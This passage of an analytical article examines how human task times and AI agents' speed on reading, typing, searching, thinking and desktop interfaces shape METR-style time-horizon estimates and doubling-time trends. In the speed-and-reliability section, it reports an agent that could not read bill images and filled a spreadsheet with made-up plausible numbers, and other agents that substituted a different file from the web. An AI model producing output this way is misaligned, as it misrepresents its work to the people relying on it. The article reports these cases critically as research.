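Many developers did not record the small changes they made after another developer reviewed their code. On tasks without AI, these changes took an average of nine minutes. The recordings can include time spent waiting for a compiler, but they also leave out the wait for a colleague's review, which could last several days, because the trial measured working time and developers could work on another task in the meantime.

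The developers' impressions are less reliable than recordings. After the trial, they estimated that AI had cut their times by 20%, when it had made them slower. But they reported the length of individual tasks fairly well. On tasks with both reported and recorded times, METR found a slowdown of 24% using the reported times and 25% using the recordings. People can apparently track how long a task took while misjudging what made it slow, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much of their time they spend thinking.

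Unaided work is also getting harder to record. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes a 2026 notice in which METR reports that more developers are declining to take part because they do not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have affected who signed up. METR considers its measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who run several AI agents at once, since the same hour can count toward several tasks.

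### What familiarity with the code saves

The open-source developers knew their code well, while METR's baseliners usually started without such knowledge. Kwa and colleagues use the word "context" for information that experienced employees have but that is not in the task description and that most outside experts lack. A program's maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from similar past bugs, and may know which file to open and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

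The issues about the missing folder and the comments in ten files, described earlier, were part of a wider comparison of maintainers and contractors. It covered five issues, which became six after METR split one in two, and contractors attempted four of the six. The maintainers graded each solution as they would in a code review. A score of 1 meant they could accept it as it was, 0.75 that it had only trivial faults, 0.25 that it needed minor changes first, and 0 that it needed fundamental rework.

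| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder in a data pipeline | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 1 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One half of the divided issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 13.8 | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

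The contractor who created the missing folder took 81 minutes, and the maintainer took five. If the contractor worked at the maintainer's speed once oriented, orientation took the other 76 minutes, or 94% of the task. The same calculation gives 82% for the change to the weighting. These percentages are upper limits, because a maintainer also diagnoses problems faster and may be a quicker programmer. The ratios of contractor time to maintainer time are also sensitive to small errors. If the maintainer had needed eight minutes instead of five, the ratio for the missing folder would fall from 16 to 10.

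Familiarity made less difference when people only had to judge a finished solution. Contractors took an average of eight minutes to score an AI system's work and maintainers took three and a half, a ratio of 2.3. The gap was smaller possibly because a proposed change shows the reviewer which code matters, leaving less to search for. The contractors also scored less consistently, with correlations of 50–60% compared with 88–91% for maintainers, so they may have saved some time by missing things.

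Four issues from one repository can't establish a typical ratio, but outsiders were sometimes slow on other software too. METR's contractors took 8 to 84 minutes on four bug fixes that annotators had expected to take an engineer familiar with the code less than 15 minutes. HCAST tasks need much less context than METR's internal issues, so the orientation time in HCAST ratings is probably well below these upper limits. The HCAST baseliners were also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which would have shortened their times.

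### Whose time matches AI performance

Kwa and colleagues ran three AI models on the same issues and concluded that contractor times predicted the models' success better than maintainer times. METR's success curve gives a rough check on this conclusion. The 50% time horizons were about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1. With b set to 1, the curve gives the following average predictions for the four issues that have both times.

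| Model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 25% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 0.43 |

The contractor times come much closer for all three models, although a review score is not quite a success rate. This suggests that an AI system starting on an unfamiliar repository is more like a contractor than a maintainer. If so, orientation time belongs in a difficulty rating, even though it can seem unrelated to the task.

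However, the match holds only on average. Based on the contractor times, o1 should have had a 26% to 36% chance of success on each issue, but it averaged at least 0.85 on two of them and scored zero on every run of the other two, one of which was adding the comments.

The evidence is also limited, because METR reports only one contractor time for each of the four issues. One contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue, and another produced a solution that the maintainers would not have accepted without changes, so 113 minutes is not a time for successful work. The three models are from 2024, and newer systems may handle unfamiliar code better.

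Kwa and colleagues also observed that contractors and AI models struggled for different reasons. Contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools and techniques in the repository. One asked "what is DVC?", which was the tool that ran the data pipeline. The models consistently knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase, and they did not always look for it. In an HCAST task that came with documentation for a programming interface, agents typically guessed how the interface worked and read the documentation only after getting an error.

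Orientation time therefore includes learning both general knowledge and the details of a particular project. An AI system may already have the general knowledge but still has to learn about the project. If the contractor on the missing folder spent 50 minutes learning about the pipeline tool and 26 finding the relevant code, only the 26 minutes correspond to work that the AI system also had to do. Similarly, an AI system may not need the time that baseliners spend remembering how port forwarding works. METR's contractor times do not separate the two kinds of learning, and they may have matched the models' performance partly by coincidence.

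### The measured shares side by side

| Work | Sample | Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks of 5–15 minutes (Kwa and colleagues) | Some of 50 recordings | Reading instructions or working out how to submit | 25–75% |
| Benchmark tasks (Kwa and colleagues) | Up to 50 recordings | Recalling relevant information | Over 25% |
| METR's internal issues (Kwa and colleagues) | 4 issues | Contractor's time beyond what the maintainer needed | 82–95% |
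| Own software, without AI (Becker and colleagues) | 30 recordings | Writing code | Higher than with AI |
| Own software, without AI (Becker and colleagues) | 30 recordings | Reading and searching | Higher than with AI |
| Own software, with AI (Becker and colleagues) | 44 recordings | Reviewing and cleaning up AI output | About 9% |
| Own software, with AI (Becker and colleagues) | 44 recordings | Waiting for AI output | 4% |

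The rows cannot be combined into one breakdown of an hour's work. Kwa and colleagues grouped the baseliners' time by purpose, while Becker and colleagues grouped the developers' time by what was visible on the screen. Looking up port forwarding counts as recalling relevant information under the first scheme and as reading documentation under the second. The "reading code" label covers both a newcomer learning how a program is organised and an expert tracking down a bug, although only the newcomer's reading is orientation. The figure for METR's internal issues comes from subtracting one person's time from another's, so it includes differences in skill as well as in activity.

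The studies also differ in who was working and what the work involved. A baseliner finishes when the answer meets the target score, while an open-source developer also writes documentation, tests and a description of the change for reviewers. All of them did technical computer work, mostly programming, and the shares of time could be quite different for an accountant or a paralegal. To put the studies on one scale, people would have to label the same recordings under both schemes and also mark when the person recorded was working something out while reading or typing.

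## How fast AI systems are at each part

A speed ratio is how many times faster an AI system does part of a task than a skilled person. A ratio of 10 means the AI system needs six seconds for something that takes a person a minute, and a ratio below 1 means the person is faster. Published studies mostly time whole tasks, so estimating the ratio for one part usually means dividing the AI system's rate on that part by a person's. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the ratios differ between parts by much more than that.

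### Reading and typing

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A person reading 240 words a minute therefore takes in about five tokens a second.

We can roughly estimate how fast a model reads from an agent's bill. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed GTA1, an AI agent that operates desktop software from screenshots and uses OpenAI's o3 for planning. GTA1 once got stuck for 18 steps while trying to change a browser's default search engine, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Input accounted for 69% of GTA1's costs overall, at $2 per million tokens. If that share also held while it was stuck, it processed about 2.9 million input tokens, or 1,800 a second. But GTA1 sends each planning prompt to the model at least four times in parallel. Counting each prompt once lowers the rate to about 700 tokens a second, which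 makes the speed ratio about 130.

The true processing speed is probably higher, since the 27 minutes also include writing plans and clicking. But most of those tokens were screenshots and notes from earlier steps, which the model received again at every step. A person does not reread the whole history of a task before each click, so the measured speed includes reading that a person would not do.

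A person typing 60 words a minute produces 1.3 tokens a second. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed 56 combinations of model and settings on identical virtual machines in *cua-speedrun*. On its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra generated 1,579 tokens per task in 75.7 seconds of its own working time, or 21 tokens a second. This is 16 times the typist's rate, even though the 75.7 seconds include processing screenshots. To compare models on an equal footing, Aggarwal and colleagues also assumed that every model generates 100 tokens a second, which is 75 times the typist's rate. At these rates, a 2,000-token program would take a model between 20 and 95 seconds and a typist 25 minutes.

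Both ratios are for a person who already knows what to type, and few programmers write new code at 60 words a minute for long. The model's tokens also include reasoning that never appears in the finished text.

### Searching and waiting

Looking something up consists of typing a query, waiting for a server and reading the results. Suppose a person types 25 characters in 5 seconds, waits 1 second and reads 240 words in a minute, which takes 66 seconds in total. At the lower rates estimated above, an AI system would need about 1.8 seconds, so the person would take 37 times as long. If the server takes 5 seconds to respond, the ratio falls to 12, because the person and the AI system both have to wait for it.

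This calculation leaves out deciding what to do with the results. Agent S2, the other agent that Abhyankar and colleagues timed, starts each task by looking for records of similar tasks and, if it has a search engine, for information on the web. This took 3% of its time on average, which would be 72 seconds of a 40-minute run. It spent most of that time writing the retrieved information into a plan.

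A build, test or training run takes the same time whoever starts it, so the speed ratio for waiting is 1. An AI system can raise the ratio by running several jobs at once. Four half-hour training runs take two hours one after another but half an hour together, which gives a ratio of 4. This requires enough hardware, and it doesn't work if the result of one run determines the settings for the next. A person can also start several runs at once, so the AI system gains time only where the person would have run them one by one.

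### Thinking

A model's thinking time is mostly the time it takes to generate reasoning text before it answers or acts. Because people don't think in tokens, the comparison has to be based on how long the model and the person each take to reach the same decision. The model's time depends on how much text it generates. The table uses made-up amounts of reasoning for a problem that takes a person 20 minutes to solve.

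| Reasoning tokens | Tokens per second | Model's time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.7 minutes | 12 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 7.9 minutes | 2.5 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 8.3 minutes | 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 21 | 40 minutes | 0.5 |

Real models differ even more in how much they write. On one set of long desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra on its high setting generated about 14,000 tokens per task, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, generated about 124,000 on its maximum setting. Kimi K3 took five times as long as Astra and scored 28.5%, compared with Astra's 75.0%. So no single speed ratio for thinking fits all models, even those released within months of each other.

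Thinking less can also make an agent slower. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task on its low reasoning setting and 268 seconds on medium, although it generated more than twice as many tokens on medium. On low, it kept repeating actions that had not worked, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations. The extra steps took more time than it saved by thinking less on each step.

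### Graphical interfaces

AI systems can be slower than people when they have to use windows, menus and buttons. Abhyankar and colleagues ran their two agents on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday desktop jobs. Changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took an agent 12 minutes. The researchers estimate that someone with basic computer skills would need less than 30 seconds, so the speed ratio is at most 0.04.

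Agent S2 spent about 3% of its time taking screenshots and carrying out actions, and GTA1 spent about 1%. Most of the time went to thinking. Agent S2 spent 76% to 96% of its time planning steps and checking their results, depending on the application, and GTA1 spent over 90% planning and choosing between plans. A person hardly thinks before opening a familiar menu, but these agents called a large model several times for every click. The calls also became slower as the history grew, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

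Agents also tend to take more steps than people. *UI-CUBE* (2025) reports 1.5 to 3.3 times as many on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. Abhyankar and colleagues give a higher range of 2.7 to 4.3 times, but they derive it from an efficiency score that penalises failed attempts as well as extra steps. Step counts are a poor guide to time. In the human trials for *OS-Omni* (2026), people averaged 89 steps and 165 seconds per task on macOS, but 46 steps and 207 seconds on Android.

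The software that connects a model to the screen adds its own delay. In the next table, the human times are the standard ones from the keystroke-level model. Aggarwal and colleagues measured the agent times from when the agent issues an action until it receives the next screenshot, which excludes the time the model takes to decide.

| Action | Person | OSWorld's standard software | Faster software |
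|---|---|---|---|
| Type 100 characters | 20 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 0.015 seconds |
| Press one key | 0.2 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Point and click | 1.3 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.028 seconds |

With the standard software, the agent is seven times faster than a person at typing a line of text and more than ten times slower at pressing a single key. Most of the delay is a fixed two-second pause after every action, which gives the application time to respond.

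By September 2026, the fastest agents had roughly caught up with people on short desktop tasks. GPT-6 Astra, on its low setting, averaged 89.5 seconds per task on 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld, and scored 90.8%. The people timed for the original *OSWorld* (2024) took a median of 112 seconds and completed 72% of the tasks. They were computer science students who had not used the software before, so a practised user might still be faster than Astra. Many other agents remain slower than the students. Kimi K3, on its maximum setting, scored almost as high as Astra but took 444 seconds.

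Part of Astra's advantage comes from issuing several actions before it looks at the screen again. It used about 19 actions per task but sent them in six batches. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra to one action at a time on its highest reasoning setting, its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds and its score stayed the same.

The gap may be wider on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports a median human time of about 1.6 hours for its tasks, while Astra on its high setting averaged 15 minutes on 52 of them. This suggests that Astra was about 6 times as fast, but the comparison is between a median and a mean, and Astra's average includes attempts that failed or only partly succeeded.

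### From the parts to the whole task

If an activity takes up 20% of a person's time and an AI system does it ten times faster, the AI system spends 2% of the person's total time on it. Adding up these percentages for all the parts gives the AI system's total time, and dividing the person's time by that total gives the overall speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / (sum of share_i / ratio_i)

Here share_i is the fraction of the person's time spent on part i, and ratio_i is the speed ratio for that part. Computer scientists use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a program speeds up when only some of it runs faster. The table applies the formula to an invented hour-long task, using ratios from the rough estimates above.

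| Part | Share of person's time | Speed ratio | AI system's time, as a share of person's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 30% | 130 | 0.2% |
| Typing | 20% | 16 | 1.3% |
| Searching | 10% | 12 | 0.8% |
| Thinking | 20% | 2.5 | 8.0% |
| Waiting | 20% | 1 | 20.0% |
| Total | 100% | – | 30.3% |

The speed-up is 1/0.303, or 3.3. The AI system finishes in about 18 minutes and spends 12 of them waiting. A plain average of the five ratios would be 32, which is far too high because the slow parts take up nearly all of the AI system's time.

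Even if the AI system did everything except the waiting instantly, it would still need those 12 minutes, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/0.20, or 5, unless the waiting gets shorter. Increasing the typing ratio from 16 to 75 raises the speed-up only from 3.3 to 3.4. Halving the waiting time by running tests in parallel raises it from 3.3 to 4.9.

A part that the AI system does more slowly than a person can limit the overall speed-up as much as waiting does. If the 10% of time spent searching were instead spent clicking through a graphical interface, with a speed ratio of 0.5, those 6 minutes would take the AI system 12 minutes, and the overall speed-up would fall to 2.

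The formula assumes, like Donders's subtraction method, that changing one part of a task leaves the others unchanged. An experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues shows how this can fail. They replaced the standard software with the faster version, which cut the average time spent carrying out actions and returning screenshots from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3 seconds. If nothing else had changed, GPT-6 Astra's average time per task would have fallen from 89.5 seconds to about 77, but it rose to 99. The screenshots now arrived before applications had finished responding, so Astra sometimes received one in which nothing seemed to have happened. In one case, it opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot without the window, and requested another almost six seconds later. It also requested longer waits and sent more batches of actions, though its score hardly changed.

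### Speed-ups measured on whole tasks

METR's RE-Bench paper reported in 2024 that AI agents could generate and test solutions to machine-learning research problems more than ten times faster than human experts. That figure doesn't measure how long an agent takes to reach a good solution, and an agent that makes many poor attempts quickly may never reach one. The models tested are also about two years old.

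*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared how long 48 freelance professionals and four agent set-ups took on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. On tasks that both the professionals and the agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast.

By the formula, a speed-up of 8.5 is possible only if waiting that the agents could not avoid took up at most 12% of the person's time. These tasks probably involved little waiting, but the agents also worked differently. They wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while the people mostly used ordinary applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. An agent that replaces an hour of editing cells with a short script skips most of the mechanical work that a speed ratio would compare. Adding up the parts of the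 person's time can therefore underestimate the speed-up.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, reports a much higher figure. Experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task, and other professionals checked these self-reported times. GPT-5 produced its answers in about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster.

This ratio doesn't account for the quality of the answer. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who reviews the model's answer and redoes the task if the answer is inadequate. Review took 109 minutes on average, and GPT-5's answer beat the human expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and the speed-up falls from 90 to 1.12. Reviewing and redoing limit the speed-up just as waiting does, since an instant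 answer from GPT-5 would raise it only to 1.14.

The calculation may underrate the model because it counts ties as failures and assumes that the expert starts over instead of correcting a mostly good answer. But it also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

### Speed and reliability

An AI system can do part of a task quickly but unreliably. A speed ratio compares two times and does not measure how often the person or the AI system gets the part right. In GDPval, GPT-4o was the fastest of the four OpenAI models timed, at 327 times the experts' speed, and had the lowest win rate, at 12.5%.

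The agents that Wang and colleagues studied worked quickly, but their success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the professionals'. One agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which the professionals found easy. It could not read the images, so it entered plausible numbers it had made up. It produced the spreadsheet quickly, and a measure of time alone would have counted this as fast reading and typing. Other agents that failed to read a file they were given searched the web for a different one.

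Speed and success can also vary separately in the same system. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of the 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 42 tasks every time and never fully completed six, so its results were very consistent, but its times varied more. On a task that involved cleaning up film titles in a spreadsheet, it took 97 seconds in one run, where it entered a formula row by row, and 40 seconds in another, where it filled all the rows at once. It received full marks both times.

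The speed of AI systems at mechanical work is therefore not a good reason to treat mechanical time as harmless. A system that reads 130 times faster than a person may still miss the one line that matters in a long document, and if it often does, tasks with a lot of reading will be hard for it. Another system may take longer than a person to make a difficult diagnosis but nearly always get it right. Finding out which parts of a task cause failures requires success rates for each part, which can't be worked out from speed ratios.

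## What the mixture does to the difficulty scale

Suppose that an AI system's chance of failing a task depends only on how much thinking the task takes a person, not on mechanical time. This assumption is too strong, because AI systems also make mistakes while reading and typing. But it lets us calculate how a difficulty scale based on total time would be distorted, and check whether real data show the same distortions.

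In one METR experiment, extra mechanical time did not seem to make a task harder for o1. Kwa and colleagues used a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents. When they gave the files and folders meaningless names, human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, presumably because people spent longer searching. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and b set to 1, METR's success curve predicts that o1's success rate should fall from 62% to 42%. Instead, it rose from 34% to 50%, probably because the instructions also changed. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", so o1 often searched for that exact phrase, missed the file because its name was "ARA report", and guessed. The new instructions did not name the report.

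Here, c is a task's thinking time and t is its total time. A system's thinking-time horizon is the value of c at which it succeeds half the time. Its total-time horizon is the figure METR would report. The gap between the two horizons depends on how c varies with t.

### The same thinking share in every task

If thinking takes up the same share s of every task, then c = s × t, and

total-time horizon = thinking-time horizon / s

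If thinking makes up 25% of total task time, a system with a thinking-time horizon of 10 minutes has a total-time horizon of 40 minutes. When its thinking-time horizon doubles to 20 minutes, its total-time horizon doubles to 80 minutes. The doubling time is therefore the same on both scales, and so is the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons.

Even if thinking takes up a constant share of task time within each field, differences in that share affect comparisons between fields. A system with a thinking-time horizon of 12 minutes would have a total-time horizon of 48 minutes in a field where thinking takes up 25% of the time, and 16 minutes in a field where it takes up 75%.

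This effect has a limit, because thinking can't take up more than 100% of a task's time. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Differences in thinking share alone could produce a 40-fold gap only if thinking took up 2.5% of software work or less, which is hard to believe. METR attributes the gap to AI systems being poor at perceiving what is on the screen. Perceiving a screen is mechanical work for a person, so the assumption that only thinking matters fails badly here.

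### A fixed overhead

Now suppose that every task includes 5 minutes of reading the instructions and working out how to submit, and the rest is thinking, so t = c + 5. The table shows a system whose thinking-time horizon doubles every six months.

| Thinking-time horizon | Total-time horizon | Increase over six months | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 minutes | – | – |
| 2 minutes | 7 minutes | 17% | 27 months |
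| 4 minutes | 9 minutes | 29% | 17 months |
| 8 minutes | 13 minutes | 44% | 11 months |
| 16 minutes | 21 minutes | 62% | 8.7 months |
| 32 minutes | 37 minutes | 76% | 7.3 months |
| 64 minutes | 69 minutes | 86% | 6.7 months |

The system improves at a constant rate, but its total-time horizon seems to accelerate. This effect shrinks as the overhead becomes a smaller part of the total. The overhead is only 7% of a 69-minute total, so an overhead of this size could not explain an acceleration among systems with horizons of several hours.

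METR's data don't fit a fixed overhead. If the overhead were 5 minutes, an increase in total time from 6 to 10 minutes would raise thinking time from 1 minute to 5, so difficulty should rise most steeply on tasks only slightly longer than the overhead. Nguyen and Fithian found nearly the opposite, a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The overhead also can't be 5 minutes on every task, since some HCAST tasks take people about a minute. Orientation time probably varies too much from task to task to act as a constant.

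### A share that changes with task length

Longer tasks might involve proportionally more thinking, because they need more design and diagnosis. They might also involve less, because people spend more of the time waiting for programs to run. A simple formula covers both possibilities:

c = k × t^g

Here k is the thinking share of a one-minute task, and g determines how the share changes with length. The share stays constant if g is 1, rises with length if g is above 1, and falls if g is below 1. To get the total-time horizon, divide the thinking-time horizon by k and raise the result to the power 1/g. Each time the thinking-time horizon doubles, the total-time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/g), which gives

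doubling time in total time = g × doubling time in thinking time

For example, suppose the thinking share rises from 20% for ten-minute tasks to 50% for 1,000-minute tasks (about 17 hours). Then g is 1.2, and a thinking-time horizon that doubles every five months appears as a total-time horizon that doubles every six months. If the share instead falls from 50% to 20% over the same range, g is 0.8 and the apparent doubling time is four months.

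Because shares have to stay between 0 and 100%, g can't be far from 1 over a wide range of task lengths. If the share rises from 25% to 75% over a 10,000-fold range of task lengths, g is 1.12. If it rises by the same amount over a sixfold range, g is 1.61. This effect can therefore distort trends that cover only a year or two of progress much more than the long-run trend.

Thinking time's share of the total also cannot rise past 100%. In the example with g at 1.2, it would reach that limit for tasks of about 520 hours. Once the total-time horizon passed that length, it would double every five months instead of six, even though the system's progress on thinking time had not changed.

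### Shares that differ among tasks of the same length

Tasks that take people the same time also differ in their thinking shares. For example, if a system has a thinking-time horizon of 12 minutes and b is 2, its chance of success is 1/(1 + (c/12)²). The table shows this system's total-time horizons on three invented sets of tasks.

| Thinking shares in the set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
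|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every task | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2.0 |
| 10% in half the tasks, 40% in the others | 60 minutes | 23 minutes | 2.6 |
| 5% in half the tasks, 80% in the others | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | 4.9 |

The system is the same in every row, but its success curve gets flatter as the tasks become less alike. On 12-minute tasks in the last set, it succeeds on almost all of those that need little thinking and 61% of the others, for an average of 80%.

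The gap in the last row is similar to the one Kwa and colleagues found in real systems. Some of this gap may come from differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, though people often take it as evidence that AI systems are unreliable. GPT-5's results also suggest this, since it always solved some tasks and never solved others of similar length.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, estimates how much difficulty varies among METR's tasks. In its statistical model, a task's difficulty depends partly on how long it takes humans and partly on a random term. By this estimate, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

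Thinking shares can't account for all of that variation. If the typical share were 20%, a task one standard deviation harder than average would need a share of 94%, and roughly 15% of tasks would need more than 100%. Errors in the human times must explain part of the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual baseline times are within a factor of about 3 of the true time, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Even if every task time were as uncertain as a researcher's estimate, removing that error would only reduce the factor of 4.7 to about 3.1. Differences in thinking share could explain much of what remains, but so could anything else that makes one task harder for AI than another.

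Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length matters most for 80% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's figure was 15 minutes. In replies to the post, METR researchers argued that their curve already reflects this variation, because they fit it to every task of a given length, hard or easy. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected that the reanalysis exaggerates the variation by treating rough estimates of human time as if they were measured.

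METR has also tried to remove the effect of errors in task times. It added extra random error to the times, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised that of its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. METR considers these figures very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction in the 50% horizon between 0% and 60%.

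The 50% horizon falls because the longest times in a noisy set of measurements tend to be overestimates. Variation in the share of time spent thinking should have a similar effect. If some tasks are long because they involve an unusual amount of typing or waiting, they will be over-represented among the longest tasks, and the best systems will get credit for hours in which people did little thinking.

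Flat success curves can have other causes. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on easy ones flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

METR also compared versions of the curve by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The version that gave every system the same steepness did best. This is the expected result if the flatness comes mainly from the tasks, since every system attempts the same ones. The evidence is weak, though, because that version may have done best simply because it had fewer numbers to estimate.

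### A check on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified provides a rough test of the formula for shares that change with length, because its task times leave out a large part of orientation. The benchmark has 500 real software issues, mostly bugs, from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that experienced developers estimated the time needed to "decide upon and implement the solution" for an engineer who has already had a few hours to get to know the code.

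The estimates fall into four ranges. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 39% of the issues are labeled "under 15 minutes", 52% "15 minutes to 1 hour" and 8% "1 to 4 hours". Only three issues have a longer label. The average size of the original fix increases with the time estimate, from 5 changed lines of code in the shortest range to 14 in the next and 50 in the 1-to-4-hour range.

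Kwa and colleagues turned each range into a single time by taking the geometric mean of its ends, which gives 3.9 minutes for the shortest range and 120 minutes for "1 to 4 hours". They had contractors attempt six of the issues. The four from the shortest range took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9. The two from the longer range averaged 131.6 minutes. The labels were too low by a factor of eight on the four easy issues and nearly right on the two hard ones.

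Measured with the labels, the horizons of models released from late 2023 through 2024 doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the labels caused the difference, since underestimating how long the easy issues take makes the weaker models' horizons too short, which exaggerates the growth.

The formula gives an estimate of how large this effect should be. It works for any two time scales, so the measured time can take the place of c and the label the place of t. The labels increase by a factor of 30.8 between the two ranges, while the measured times increase by a factor of 4. That makes g equal to log 4 / log 30.8, or about 0.40, and

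measured time ≈ 19 × label^0.40

A doubling time of 70 days on the labels then corresponds to 70/0.40, or about 173 days, in measured time. The next table applies the same conversion to each model's horizon.

| Model | Horizon on the labels | Converted to measured time | Horizon on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.8 minutes | 18 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 1106 | 1.2 minutes | 20 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
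| GPT-4o | 6.0 minutes | 39 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 5.9 minutes | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 17 minutes | 60 minutes | 29 minutes |
| o1 | 51 minutes | 93 minutes | 39 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grows 62-fold using the labels, 5.3-fold after the conversion and 6.1-fold on METR's tasks. The conversion brings the growth close to METR's figure but overcorrects somewhat. The converted horizons are still two to four times longer than those on METR's tasks, possibly because the models had seen these public projects during training.

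All of this is based on six issues. The corrected doubling time is 173 days, but it rises to 262 without the issue that took 8 minutes and falls to 141 without the one that took 84 minutes. The conversion also gives implausible results for long tasks. It implies that a job labelled as eight hours would take less than four hours for someone who also has to learn the code. Brand and Denain think METR's sample is too small to support strong conclusions, and they point out that nobody has specified how well the contractors knew these projects.

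The 143-day figure isn't firm either. In an exploratory analysis of 2024 models on HCAST and RE-Bench alone, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about three months, much closer to the 70 days based on the labels. Newer models can't settle the question because, as OpenAI explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

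The comparison shows that leaving out part of the human time can roughly double the apparent speed of progress if that part takes up a larger share of short tasks than of long ones. It does not show which scale measures difficulty better, and more data would not change that.

### Clocks that start and stop at different points

METR's three task sets also follow different timing rules, and other researchers use different rules again.

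| Scale | Orientation | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | Leaves out general instructions and background | Almost none, since each task is one step |
| HCAST | Included | Included |
| RE-Bench | Included in a fixed eight hours | Included in a fixed eight hours |
| SWE-bench Verified labels | Leave out learning the code | Not specified |
| ADEPTS | Not specified | Leaves out passive waiting |

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework for describing what AI agents can do, sorts agents into five tiers by how long their tasks would take a competent person, from under a minute to more than a week. It counts only the time when the person is active. A job with 40 minutes of work and a three-hour training run would therefore belong in the tier for a minute to an hour, although its total time would put it in the tier for an hour to a day. The framework contains no measured times,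 so it can't show whether leaving out waiting improves the scale.

In METR's suite, GPT-3.5 got 95% of the SWAA tasks right but only 1% of the HCAST tasks. A change in timing rules between the two sets may contribute to this drop, but many of the HCAST tasks also take people hours.

If only thinking time matters, however, the timing rules should make the drop smaller. Suppose that 75 seconds of a two-minute HCAST task go to reading the instructions and working out how to submit. Under SWAA's rules, the same task would count as 45 seconds. An AI system should therefore succeed at it more often than the trend from SWAA predicts for a two-minute task. Using SWAA's rules for both sets would move the short HCAST tasks closer to the SWAA tasks on the time scale without changing their success rates, which would make the drop steeper.

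Something else must be causing it. Most SWAA tasks ask for a single choice or a short answer, while HCAST tasks require an agent to give commands to a computer and respond to the results. GPT-3 often failed to write commands in the required format. Orientation may also be hard in itself for AI systems, which would give HCAST a source of failure that SWAA mostly lacks. Either explanation contradicts the assumption that only thinking matters.

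The shape of the drop is also uncertain because METR has few tasks that take between 15 seconds and 4 minutes. Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes.

### What METR's sensitivity analysis covers

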